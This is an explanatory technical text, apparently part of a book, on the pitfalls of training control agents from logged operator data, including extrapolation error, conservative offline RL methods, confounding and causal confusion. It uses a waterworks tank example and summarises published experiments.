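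Any estimate above 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.1, would make the agent leave the normal level on purpose. With an estimate between 10 and 11.1, the agent would stay at the normal level but cause an overflow if the level reached high.

The tank's reward rule allows a simple check for this fault. No step earns more than 1, so no total can exceed 10, and an estimate of 12.6 must be wrong. Engineers can set an alarm for impossible values or cap the estimates at 10. With the cap, opening at normal would be worth only 9, so the agent would hold there, but opening and closing would have equal estimates at high. The check is weaker in a plant where even good shifts earn far less than the theoretical maximum, because an estimate can then be much too high and still fall below that maximum.

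### Extrapolation error and coverage

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this fault *extrapolation error*. It is a wrong value estimate for an action that the data rarely or never contains. They list three related causes:

- **Absent data.** The log has no record of the action in that state, as with opening the valve at high.
- **Too few samples of a random result.** If a valve sticks one time in ten and the operator has used it three times without trouble, the log makes it look perfectly reliable.
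- **Uneven training.** A network trained on thousands of holds at normal and three closures at high fits the holds best, even if the agent's own policy would often take the tank to high.

*Coverage* is how well the log includes the states that the agent's own policy would reach and the actions it would take, so it depends on the policy as well as the log. A log of a quiet shift with the valve at its normal setting covers a policy of holding the valve there, but not a policy of opening it. Adding more records of the same kind of shift would not change that.

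If the agent controlled the valve, one overflow would replace its estimate of 14 with −10. A background agent keeps the false estimate, just as its table kept a starting value of 20.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated hopping robot. They used a standard learning method for continuous actions and trained agents that never acted during training on three kinds of data:

| Source of the data | Result for the agent that did not act |
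|---|---|
| One million varied steps from another agent's whole training run | Unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Another agent's steps, with both agents learning from them at the same time | Much worse than the other agent in every trial |
| One million steps from a trained expert | Value estimates grew out of control and the agent failed to learn |

The setup in the second row is close to shadow training, but with a program in place of the operator. The third row suggests that a company would be taking a risk by recording only its best operator.

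### The tandem experiments

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) studied the second arrangement in detail. Its approach was modelled on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

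In the *tandem* version, an active agent plays a video game and learns from the results. A passive agent with the same network design but different random starting weights learns from the same batches of records in the same order. It plays only in tests, which add nothing to its training data. The experiment covered 57 Atari games, and each run lasted 200 rounds of a million steps.

The passive agents generally learned poorly from data that was good enough for their active partners. The active and passive networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but agreed less about other actions. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded states, on average across the games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the error grew as training continued.

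A second version, the *forked tandem*, removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained an agent normally, then made an exact copy of it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy learned from the original's games. The copy started with a policy that already played well, and the data came from that same policy, but its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. When the copy learned instead from a fixed store of the original's past experience, its performance declined similarly but more slowly.

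This result matters for shadow training that runs for months, because an agent may reach a good policy and then lose it by continuing to learn from a competent operator. Engineers should therefore keep earlier versions of the agent, since the newest may not be the best.

#### Separating the causes

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes. The first is *bootstrapping*, the use of the agent's own estimates as targets for further estimates, which is how the 14 became 12.6 in the tank. The others are the distribution of the data and *function approximation*, the use of a network that generalises from one case to another instead of a table. They changed one feature of the experiment at a time:

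| Change | Effect on the passive agent's shortfall |
|---|---|
| Passive agent uses the active agent's estimates as targets | Slightly smaller |
| Active agent takes more random actions | Smaller |
| Game randomly repeats the agent's previous action | Little change |
| Passive agent learns from a larger store of past steps | Somewhat smaller, and appears later |
| Passive agent makes more updates on the same data | Larger |
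| Both agents have wider networks | Smaller |
| Both agents have deeper networks | Larger |
| Passive agent trains only its last layer and shares the rest | Almost none left |
| 10–20% of the passive agent's data comes from its own play | Much smaller |
| Half of its data comes from its own play | None left |

The tests of network width and depth used small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, instead of Atari games.

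Bootstrapping made the problem worse but wasn't its main cause. When the passive agent used the active agent's targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to its partner, but it still played badly. In another test, the copied agent learned without bootstrapping, only predicting the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions became accurate on the recorded data, but it failed when it chose actions by their predicted reward, because the predictions for rarely recorded actions were wrong.

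A small prediction error on the operator's log is therefore poor evidence that an agent could do her job. Learning the value of the operator's own policy and then improving that policy by one step is also limited. It works when the values are exact, but a network's values may be accurate only for the actions she usually takes.

The passive agents learned poorly mainly because narrow data came together with a network that generalises too freely. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution" unless something restrains it. A background agent probably faces a harder problem, because a trained operator makes few mistakes for it to learn from. The passive agents saw many mistakes, since their data came from active agents that started out knowing nothing and kept taking some random actions.

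#### Learning a model of the system does not remove the problem

An agent can also use the log to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and then practise inside that model. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with such agents on 31 simulated tasks, and the passive agents again generally did worse than the active ones.

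If the model wrongly predicts a high reward in an unfamiliar situation, the policy learns to go there. An active agent soon discovers the error and corrects the model, but a passive agent keeps training on the mistake. In a simple maze, the places on the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in its training data. For the two kinds of passive agent, the medians were 54.5 and 37, and neither reached the goal.

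Training the passive agents on only the later, more skilled half of the active agent's experience made them perform even worse. Adding 10% of their own experience largely restored their performance. When Chen and colleagues let the agents act only if their model's errors were unusually large, about 6% of their own experience was enough on average. In shadow training, even 1% would require letting the agent move the valve, which should wait until the handover.

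### Four ways to restrain the agent

An agent that cannot test its estimates can at least avoid relying on those unsupported by data. Most offline reinforcement learning methods do this in one of four ways.

#### Allow only actions that the operator takes

*Batch-constrained Q-learning*, or BCQ, comes from the 2018 paper that named extrapolation error. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a simpler version for systems with a short list of possible actions. The agent first trains a clone G, which estimates the probability that the operator takes each action. It then chooses by this rule:

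$$\pi(s) = \underset{a\,:\;G(a\mid s)\,/\,\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a\mid s)\;>\;\tau}{\arg\max}\; Q(s,a)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value among those the operator takes often enough. An action qualifies if its probability, divided by that of the operator's most common action, exceeds the threshold τ. The same restriction applies to the next action in each update. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation.

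Suppose the operator closes the valve in 95% of high readings, holds in 5% and never opens it. The ratios are 1 for closing, about 0.05 for holding and 0 for opening. With τ at 0.3, only closing qualifies. The value of a high tank is then 10, the network's 14 is never used in an update, and opening at a normal reading has its correct value of 9.

#### Lower the values of unseen actions

*Conservative Q-learning* leaves every action available but adds a penalty to the training formula. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this version:

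$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here μ is the operator's policy, y is the usual target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state), and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum over actions pushes all Q-values down, the highest ones most. The next term pushes the values of the operator's actions back up. If the estimates at high are 14 for opening, 10 for closing and 9 for holding, about 98% of the downward push falls on opening. The value of opening falls because the log has no record of that action at high, so the next term doesn't push it back up.

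Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that the data contains every action in every recorded state. An operator's log does not, so the proof does not guarantee safety at the waterworks.

#### Never use the value of an unseen action

*Implicit Q-learning*, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids the question of what an unseen action is worth. The agent learns a separate value V(s) for each state, using only recorded actions:

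$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\kappa-\mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

The symbol **1**(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. If κ is 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V is the average value of the operator's actions. If κ is 0.9, an action valued above V counts nine times as much as one valued below it, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded action. Neither formula uses an estimate for opening the valve at high.

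The agent then learns its policy by imitation, giving each recorded action the weight exp(β(Q − V)). A larger β makes the agent favour the operator's better actions more strongly.

#### Train several networks and use the lowest estimate

Networks with different starting weights tend to agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train N networks and use the lowest of their estimates. If the estimates follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average about

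$$m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and π is the number 3.14. The multiplier of σ is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500.

Suppose the estimates for opening at high average 14 with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of two is about 12.2, so the agent would still open the valve and cause a flood. The lowest of ten is about 9.3, so the agent would close it. But if the networks resemble one another and the standard deviation is only 1, even 500 of them lower the estimate only to 11, and the agent would open the valve at high. An and colleagues needed 500 networks on one dataset because the networks' estimates changed in similar ways as the action changed. Training the networks to differ reduced the number needed to about a tenth.

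Later work reduced it further. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with only two value networks, can match or exceed the ensemble of An and colleagues.

### What caution costs when the operator is mediocre

These restraints protect the agent by keeping it close to what the operator does, so they can also preserve her faults. Suppose another operator always holds at normal, but at high she closes the valve only one time in ten and otherwise holds. The value v of a high tank under her control satisfies

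$$v=0.1\times10+0.9\times0.9\,v\quad\Rightarrow\quad v\approx5.3$$

Closing at once would be worth 10, and her log contains enough examples of closing to show this. But she closes only one-ninth as often as she holds, a ratio of about 0.11, so BCQ with τ set to 0.3 excludes closing. The agent then holds at high forever and earns nothing, which is worse than the operator does.

Implicit Q-learning handles the same log more gracefully. With κ at 0.9, the value of a high tank satisfies

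$$0.9\times0.1\times(10-V)=0.1\times0.9\times(V-0.9V)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V\approx9.1$$

The left side is the upward pull from the rare closures, and the right side is the downward pull from the frequent holds. With κ at 0.5 the answer would be 5.3, the operator's own value. How often the agent closes the valve then depends on β:

| Controller | What it does at high | True value of a high tank |
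|---|---|---|
| The operator | Closes one time in ten | 5.3 |
| Q-learning with an estimate of 14 for opening | Opens | −10 |
| BCQ, τ = 0.3 | Holds for ever | 0 |
| BCQ, τ = 0.1 | Closes at once | 10 |
| Implicit Q-learning, κ = 0.9, β = 1 | Closes 41% of the time | 8.7 |
| Implicit Q-learning, κ = 0.9, β = 3 | Closes 96% of the time | Nearly 10 |

Fujimoto and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a system without randomness, batch-constrained Q-learning does at least as well as the operator from any recorded state. The theorem applies when the agent stores its value estimates in a table and may use any recorded action, however rare. The poor result at τ = 0.3 doesn't contradict it, because the threshold excludes rare actions. They are excluded because a network's estimates for them may be unreliable.

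Conservative Q-learning has a similar bias. In a version that evaluates one fixed policy π, each update subtracts α(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1) from the target, where μ is the operator's policy. With α = 1 and a policy that always closes at high, the penalty is about 0.05 if the operator closes 95% of the time and 9 if she closes 10% of the time.

The safest setting therefore depends on how good the operator is, which the engineers may not know. A strict setting suits an expert whose rare actions are mostly slips, but it does the most damage with a mediocre operator, whose rare actions may include her best ones. In 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues compared offline methods on Atari games, using ten million steps from a single half-trained agent. The older methods failed to beat that agent. BCQ matched or exceeded the agent's performance with the agent's random actions removed, a result they likened to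 robust imitation.

### What the methods achieve now

By 2026 none of these methods was a reliable default. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten imitation and offline reinforcement learning methods on 114 simulated datasets, using nearly a million hours of processor time. No method won everywhere, and on tasks with continuous actions the leader depended on who or what had produced the data:

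| Source of the data | Datasets | Leading method |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | Cloning with action chunks |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | Implicit Q-learning |
| Scripts | 8 | BCQ |
| Planners and trained agents together | 6 | Cloning with action chunks |
| Clones, wholly or in part | 4 | Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past steps and a target score |

The first row is closest to shadow training. Another form of cloning came second on human data, where implicit Q-learning and ReBRAC did much worse. Conservative Q-learning came last overall on continuous tasks but third on Atari.

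One simple method uses the reward only to select the highest-scoring recorded runs, then trains an agent to imitate them. It did surprisingly well, ranking first on the Atari games and fourth on the human data. A waterworks could try it in an afternoon by scoring old shifts and training an agent to imitate the best ones.

Seven human datasets are too few to be conclusive, and all the tasks were simulated. Omi and colleagues also tuned each method in a way that a background agent can't be tuned. For most combinations of method and dataset, they tried about 200 settings and tested each resulting policy by letting it act 100 times. The choice of settings usually affected the score more than random variation between training runs did, and most of the improvement on continuous tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried. A plant without a simulator cannot safely test even one setting this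 way, so results there are likely to be worse.

Newer methods continue to improve the scores. Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, report an average success rate 14% higher than the strongest competitor's on 100 tasks from OGBench, a collection of difficult simulated problems. Their agent learns to predict the state many steps ahead without predicting each step in between. Its training formula still has a term that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, and it sometimes uses recorded actions when making predictions, because the predictions can be wrong for unseen actions.

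#### Whether more data and larger models help

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard methods on four long tasks, including one where a robot arm has to move eight cubes. The methods had up to a billion recorded steps to learn from, about a thousand times the usual amount. Conditions were also unusually favourable, with exact readings instead of images and data varied enough to cover the tasks. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the cubes. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

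Park and colleagues blame these failures on the length of the tasks. Missing actions cannot explain them, because the data was broad. Each Q-learning target relies on another estimate, so small errors add up over a long task. If every target in the tank is too high by 0.1, the value of holding forever ends up too high by 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1. An agent that adds up five recorded rewards before using an estimate relies on estimates less often, so the same error in each target leads to a final error of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.24.

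Methods that shortened the chain of estimates, or divided the task into smaller goals, did much better with the same data. One that did both was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. It also assumes the recorded actions are nearly optimal over short stretches, which may not be true of an ordinary operator. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that learning only from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data. For example, if priming a pump saves money only 20 steps later, ten-step segments would not show why priming is worthwhile.

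Larger datasets therefore help when they contain new situations and the learning method can use them. After ten years of data from one operator holding at normal, the value of opening at high would still be unknown.

*RL Token* (2026) combines imitation with practice on real robots. It starts with a type of robot model that learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. It then improves the model by reinforcement learning on the robot itself, because good demonstrations of high-precision tasks are hard to collect in large numbers. This suggests that even a very large collection of human demonstrations can leave gaps that a robot needs its own attempts to fill, though the paper does not test learning purely from a log.

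### Why a skilled operator gives the narrowest data, and how to widen it

The tank has nine combinations of level and action. A flawless operator who starts at normal records only one of them, holding at normal, however long she works. If some of her shifts start at low or high, she also records opening at low and closing at high, for a total of three. Her log then shows the best action at each level, but not why the other actions are worse.

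Less consistent operators fill in more of the table. One who distrusts the gauge sometimes holds when it reads high, and another occasionally opens or closes by mistake when it reads normal. Together their logs cover six of the nine combinations. The missing three are holding at low, closing at low and opening at high, and only opening at high is dangerous.

A dataset's size and coverage can also differ in larger systems. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) classes the human demonstrations in one widely used set of robot-hand tasks as narrow, at 5,000 to 10,000 steps each. It classes larger datasets that mix demonstrations with a clone's attempts as moderate. The clone's errors may help because they take the hand to positions that a skilled person would avoid.

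With recordings of several operators, a Q-learning agent can also combine the better parts of each person's behaviour, because it values each action by its result. Suppose one operator corrects a high level promptly but is slow to act when the level is low, and another does the opposite. The agent can learn to correct both promptly, whereas a clone of the pooled log would reproduce a mixture of their good and bad habits. The operators must choose different actions, though. In the tandem experiments, random actions by the active agent helped, but random behaviour by the game made little difference.

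Engineers can also arrange *recovery drills*, in which the operator moves the system slightly out of its normal state and then brings it back. At the waterworks, she might raise the level to high during a quiet hour, with a colleague watching the overflow pipe, and then close the valve. A clone or a restrained agent can then learn the correct response to a high level from her example. Smart and Kaelbling's joystick driver produced similar data on purpose.

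Drills do not correct the estimate of 14, because no sensible drill includes opening the valve at high. If the engineers already understand a danger, they can add a record by hand (high, open, −10, run ends) or forbid the action. They should label the added record so nobody mistakes it for a real event. Ordinary logs will contain far more quiet steps than recoveries, so the agent should sample the drill records more often during training, much as Pomerleau's software kept examples of rare bends in memory.

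Experiments with simulated agents suggest that some deliberate variety in the data helps. Chen and colleagues found that passive agents did much better on data from agents that sought out unfamiliar situations. But on the hardest tasks, data from pure exploration was worse than data from agents pursuing the task, because much of it was irrelevant. Data from agents that combined the two aims worked better on one of those tasks, in which a four-legged robot learned to run from camera images. None of these experiments involved human operators, but the results suggest that drills that start from plausible mistakes and end with a return to normal would be more useful than an hour of turning the valve at random.

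## When the operator knows something the agent cannot see

Recovery drills add states and actions to the log, but the agent may still lack the information that the operator used to choose those actions. When an agent is said to have "the same observations" as the operator, this usually means that it reads the same instruments. The operator at the waterworks also hears the pump, smells a motor running hot, remembers that the valve stuck last week, and knows from a phone call that the fire brigade is about to draw water. When she acts on any of this *hidden information*, the log records her action without the reason for it.

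*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a mismatch can hurt a learner's performance in simulated driving. The expert was a program that knew the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, even those behind obstacles. The learner that copied it had only sensors such as cameras, so it saw the expert brake for no visible reason. The researchers then limited the expert to hazards within the learner's view and made it more cautious where the learner could not judge speeds. With the same amount of data, the learner's score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, although the expert drove no better than before. On short routes the gain was only about 1.4 points. The engineers at the waterworks cannot stop a human operator from hearing the pump, so they have to give the agent more information instead.

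### A pump that only the operator hears

Suppose the water level stays normal for 1,000 recorded minutes, but in 200 of them the pump is faulty and makes a knocking sound that no sensor detects. The operator closes the valve when she hears the knocking and leaves it as it is otherwise. A new reward rule counts damage to the pump, and each minute is independent of the others.

| Pump | Minutes | Operator's action | Reward | What the other action would earn |
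|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | Hold | 1 | 0.5 |
| Faulty | 200 | Close | 0.5 | −2 |

The last column never appears in the log. The agent finds that holding earned 1.0 on average and closing 0.5, so it learns to hold every time. If it controlled the valve, it would earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 per minute, while the operator earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. An agent that always closed the valve would earn 0.5, so the averages in the log rank the two actions in the wrong order.

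This is *confounding*, in which something unrecorded affects both the choice of action and its result. Holding looks good because the operator holds only when it is safe. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that an action's true effect generally cannot be worked out from such records without further assumptions or information.

A million more minutes would give the same two averages, and the agent would only become more confident in them. The restraints described in the previous section do not help either, because they guard against actions the operator rarely takes, and holding is her most common action. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) likewise found that conservative Q-learning could not correct for hidden factors, and that adding good-quality recorded data did not help.

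Cloning the operator is no safer. A clone that picks the operator's most common action always holds. A clone that matches the operator's frequencies closes in a random fifth of all minutes. It earns about 0.42, because it holds in four out of five faulty minutes.

Judging by the log alone, the operator seems to waste half a point every fifth minute. These closures, like the waits of the operator who distrusts the gauge, could be a mistake or a sensible precaution.

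### The operator's intended action as evidence

The operator's choice reveals some of the information the agent is missing. If she reaches to close the valve when the level is normal, the pump is probably faulty.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, showed that a person's choice can be valuable even when the person is usually wrong. In their simulated example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The agent knows the patient's level of corticosteroid, a hormone, and the exact rules of the simulation. It does not know the patient's mood or financial circumstances, which determine whether the drug will help. The physician knows both but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Their probabilities give these chances that the patient is healthy after a visit:

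| Hormone level | Any choice that ignores mood and finances | Physician's choice | Opposite of the physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 25% | 85% |
| High | 45% | 15% | 75% |

The hormone level alone doesn't indicate which treatment is better, so an agent that observes nothing else does no better than chance. If the agent also observes which treatment the physician intends to give, it can choose the other treatment and outperform both the physician and an agent that sees only the hormone level.

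Zhang and Bareinboim call this a *counterfactual agent*. It observes the state s and the human's intended action x′, then chooses the action x with the highest value of

$$E[\,Y_x \mid s, x'\,]$$

where Y_x is the reward that would follow if the agent did x. For an agent that plans ahead, later rewards count too. The best counterfactual agent is never worse than the best agent without this information, since it can always ignore it. The two are equally good if the human's decision depends only on things that the agent also observes.

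| Who decides | Total reward when the agent knows the rules | Average reward when it learns by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual agent | 19,650 | 79.3 |
| Agent that ignores the physician | 12,162 | 50.2 |
| Random choice | 12,147 | 49.2 |
| Physician | 4,649 | 19.2 |

In a third experiment, the agent could consult the physician only part of the time. Its total reward was 13,023 when the limit was 10% of the time and 18,736 when it was 90%.

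Zhang and Bareinboim designed the example to illustrate the point, and few real physicians are wrong so consistently. Mood and finances in the example also change at random between visits, so the agent can treat each intention separately. A pump fault, however, may last for hours, so an agent at the waterworks would need to keep a running estimate of the pump's condition from the operator's recent choices.

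Shadow training can teach only part of this policy. In a shadow log, the executed action is always the one the operator intended, so the agent learns the results of following her intentions but not of overruling her. In the second experiment, 5,000 such records still helped the counterfactual agent settle on a good policy after 2 rounds of training instead of 25, but it had to learn the remaining values by overruling the physician.

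At the waterworks, an agent that followed the operator's intention would earn 0.9, the same as she does. If she left the control room and the agent went back to always holding, it would earn 0.4. Her intention is also informative only while she keeps listening to the pump, and she may stop listening once the agent controls the valve.

### When the agent sees too much

Extra inputs can also make an agent worse. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone trained on images that include the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light alone. When that clone drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A clone trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives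 this example. *Causal confusion* means relying on something that accompanies the operator's action but does not cause it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) connects this fault with confounding, since the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in two control tasks and three Atari games by giving clones the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. These clones predicted unseen expert actions with almost no error, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without the extra input or never did. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A clone that received the car's past positions predicted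 human driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The previous action usually predicts the next one well because people tend to continue what they are doing. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, recorded at ten steps per second. A program that always repeats the previous action is wrong at only one of the 600 steps, when the light turns green, but if it controlled the car, the car would never start moving.

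*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) looked for this "copycat" behaviour in six simulated robots. The clones saw the robot's joint positions at the last two steps but not its speeds. The researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and more predictable clones tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement.

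Shadow training hides this fault because the previous action in the log is always the operator's. She makes each change at the right time, so a copycat appears accurate even though it follows one step behind her. After handover, the previous action is the agent's own, so nobody starts the change. Agents that learn from rewards can have the same fault if they rely on a clone of the operator to decide which actions to allow, as batch-constrained Q-learning does.

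#### Proposed cures

De Haan and colleagues train one network with many different combinations of inputs hidden, then search for the combination that controls the system best. Tens of trial runs removed most of the harm in the two control tasks. They also tried asking the expert about states where different combinations led to different actions, which helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. In shadow training, the agent would be able to ask the operator questions but not make trial runs, because the operator controls the system.

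Wen and colleagues' method needs only the recorded data. A second network learns to predict the previous action from the clone's internal features, and the clone learns features that make this prediction harder. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the clone can keep the information about the past that it needs to choose that action. The method raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296 and a hopping robot's from 293 to 1,086, though the experts' rewards were 2,428 and 1,780. The improvement with camera images was not significant.

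Another approach is to vary how each run begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this variation to work out which inputs to hide, without asking the expert questions. Recovery drills could supply similar data if the engineers chose the starting levels at random, because the starting level would then not depend on what the operator had just done.

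Some driving systems randomly remove the car's past motion during training, which *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists as an existing remedy. Random removal did worse than the newer methods in both de Haan's and Wen's experiments.

### Large driving and robot models

Larger models have not solved the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a driving model can score competitively using only the car's own motion and its route.

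*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, a large model that receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and plans a path. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of its planned paths ran into the obstacle, even though a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal image features. Removing the car's recent motion from the inputs changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

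The model's written reasoning barely affected its plan. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of written explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that giving the model contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and rapid acceleration, hardly changed its path. The model could plan a stop, however. When Cercola and colleagues used the obstacle's exact position to steer the path as the unchanged model generated it, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%.

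This fault would be hard to detect from ordinary driving logs. In 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the planned paths hit the object. Most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required the driver to brake. People seldom drive fast towards an obstacle in their lane, so the logs contain few moments when keeping the same speed is the wrong choice.

Removing the suspicious input can make a model worse. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that another driving model scored slightly lower without data on the car's own motion (86.2, down from 86.8) and was less robust to blurred images. A driver needs to know the car's speed to judge when to brake, even though a model can misuse that information.

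Robot models have a similar difficulty with memory. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that older clones, trained to minimise squared error, copied their past actions too closely, while diffusion models used them too little. Training the diffusion models to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled their average success rate.

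Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, argue that the underlying problem is that expert recordings contain only a tiny share of the histories a robot can produce. In one simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers trained its network to predict that count, which improved accuracy on new expert recordings. In the robot's own attempts, though, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. Showing the robot only a few important past images, such as those from the moment it pressed each button, worked better. On real robots, the success rate with this method was 70% higher than with the best alternative.

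There is no settled way to train robot models with memory. Torne and colleagues train the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freeze it. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that freezing usually helped, but Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it did harm. *RoboDojo* (2026) concludes that models with memory can do better than those without it but are still far from reliable.

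The agent's own proposed action is also a false clue. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on an operator's takeovers to correct a large robot model. The network had to learn the operator's action minus the model's. If it receives the model's action as an input, it can subtract that action exactly, but it must then learn the operator's whole action from a few examples. With this input, the success rate in a simulated task was 40%, compared with 57.5% for the large model alone and 95% for the same method without the input. Engineers who store proposed actions beside the observations should therefore keep them out of the inputs for this kind of learning.

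### Habits, mistakes and disagreements

An operator's habits and her skill appear in the log as the same kind of pattern. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a robot packs a fast-food order. Every training run began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed a burger first. The models learned this as a rigid rule and lost track of which items they had packed.

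Guo and colleagues found that even an operator's pace can mislead an agent. People guiding a robot by remote control slow down near the target to make fine adjustments. A network that learned this pace as part of the task succeeded in 77.5% of trials, compared with 95% for one that learned only the path.

A clone that picks the operator's most common action doesn't copy rare mistakes, so occasional slips harm it less than consistent bad habits do. Training with a reward can correct habits as well as slips, but in the pump example the same kind of correction removed the closures that protected the pump.

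Disagreement between operators is also ambiguous, because one may be wrong, one may know more, or both choices may work equally well. Results alone don't show which is true, because managers may give the hardest shifts to the best operator, making that operator's methods look worse than a novice's.

### Checks for missing and misleading information

The easiest check is to ask the operators. Engineers can find minutes when the clone predicted, with high confidence, a different action from the one the operator took, then replay them for her the same day and ask what she noticed. People cannot always name their cues, so the engineers should also show the recorded readings to a second operator and ask what she would do. If she would have left the valve alone when the first operator closed it, the readings may lack something the first operator used.

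Engineers can also compare operators in matched situations. Suppose a second operator wears ear defenders, so she never hears the knocking and always holds when the level is normal. Her holds earn 0.4 on average, while the first operator's holds earn 1.0 at the same readings. If the readings contained everything relevant, holding would earn the same on average for both operators. The comparison is fair only if the pump is equally likely to be faulty on both operators' shifts. Equal averages would not rule out hidden information, since both operators might hear the pump.

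If operators mention the knocking, the engineers can fit a vibration sensor and test whether it helps a clone predict the operator's actions on shifts it wasn't trained on. Suppose the sensor raises a flag in 90% of faulty minutes and 5% of healthy ones. The clone's accuracy then rises from 80% to 94%, which suggests that the sensor detects something the operator uses. But a lamp that came on whenever the valve closed would raise accuracy to 100%, because, like the brake light, it would be a result of the operator's action. The clone should therefore receive only readings taken before the operator acts, and the engineers should check that her earlier actions could not have caused those readings.

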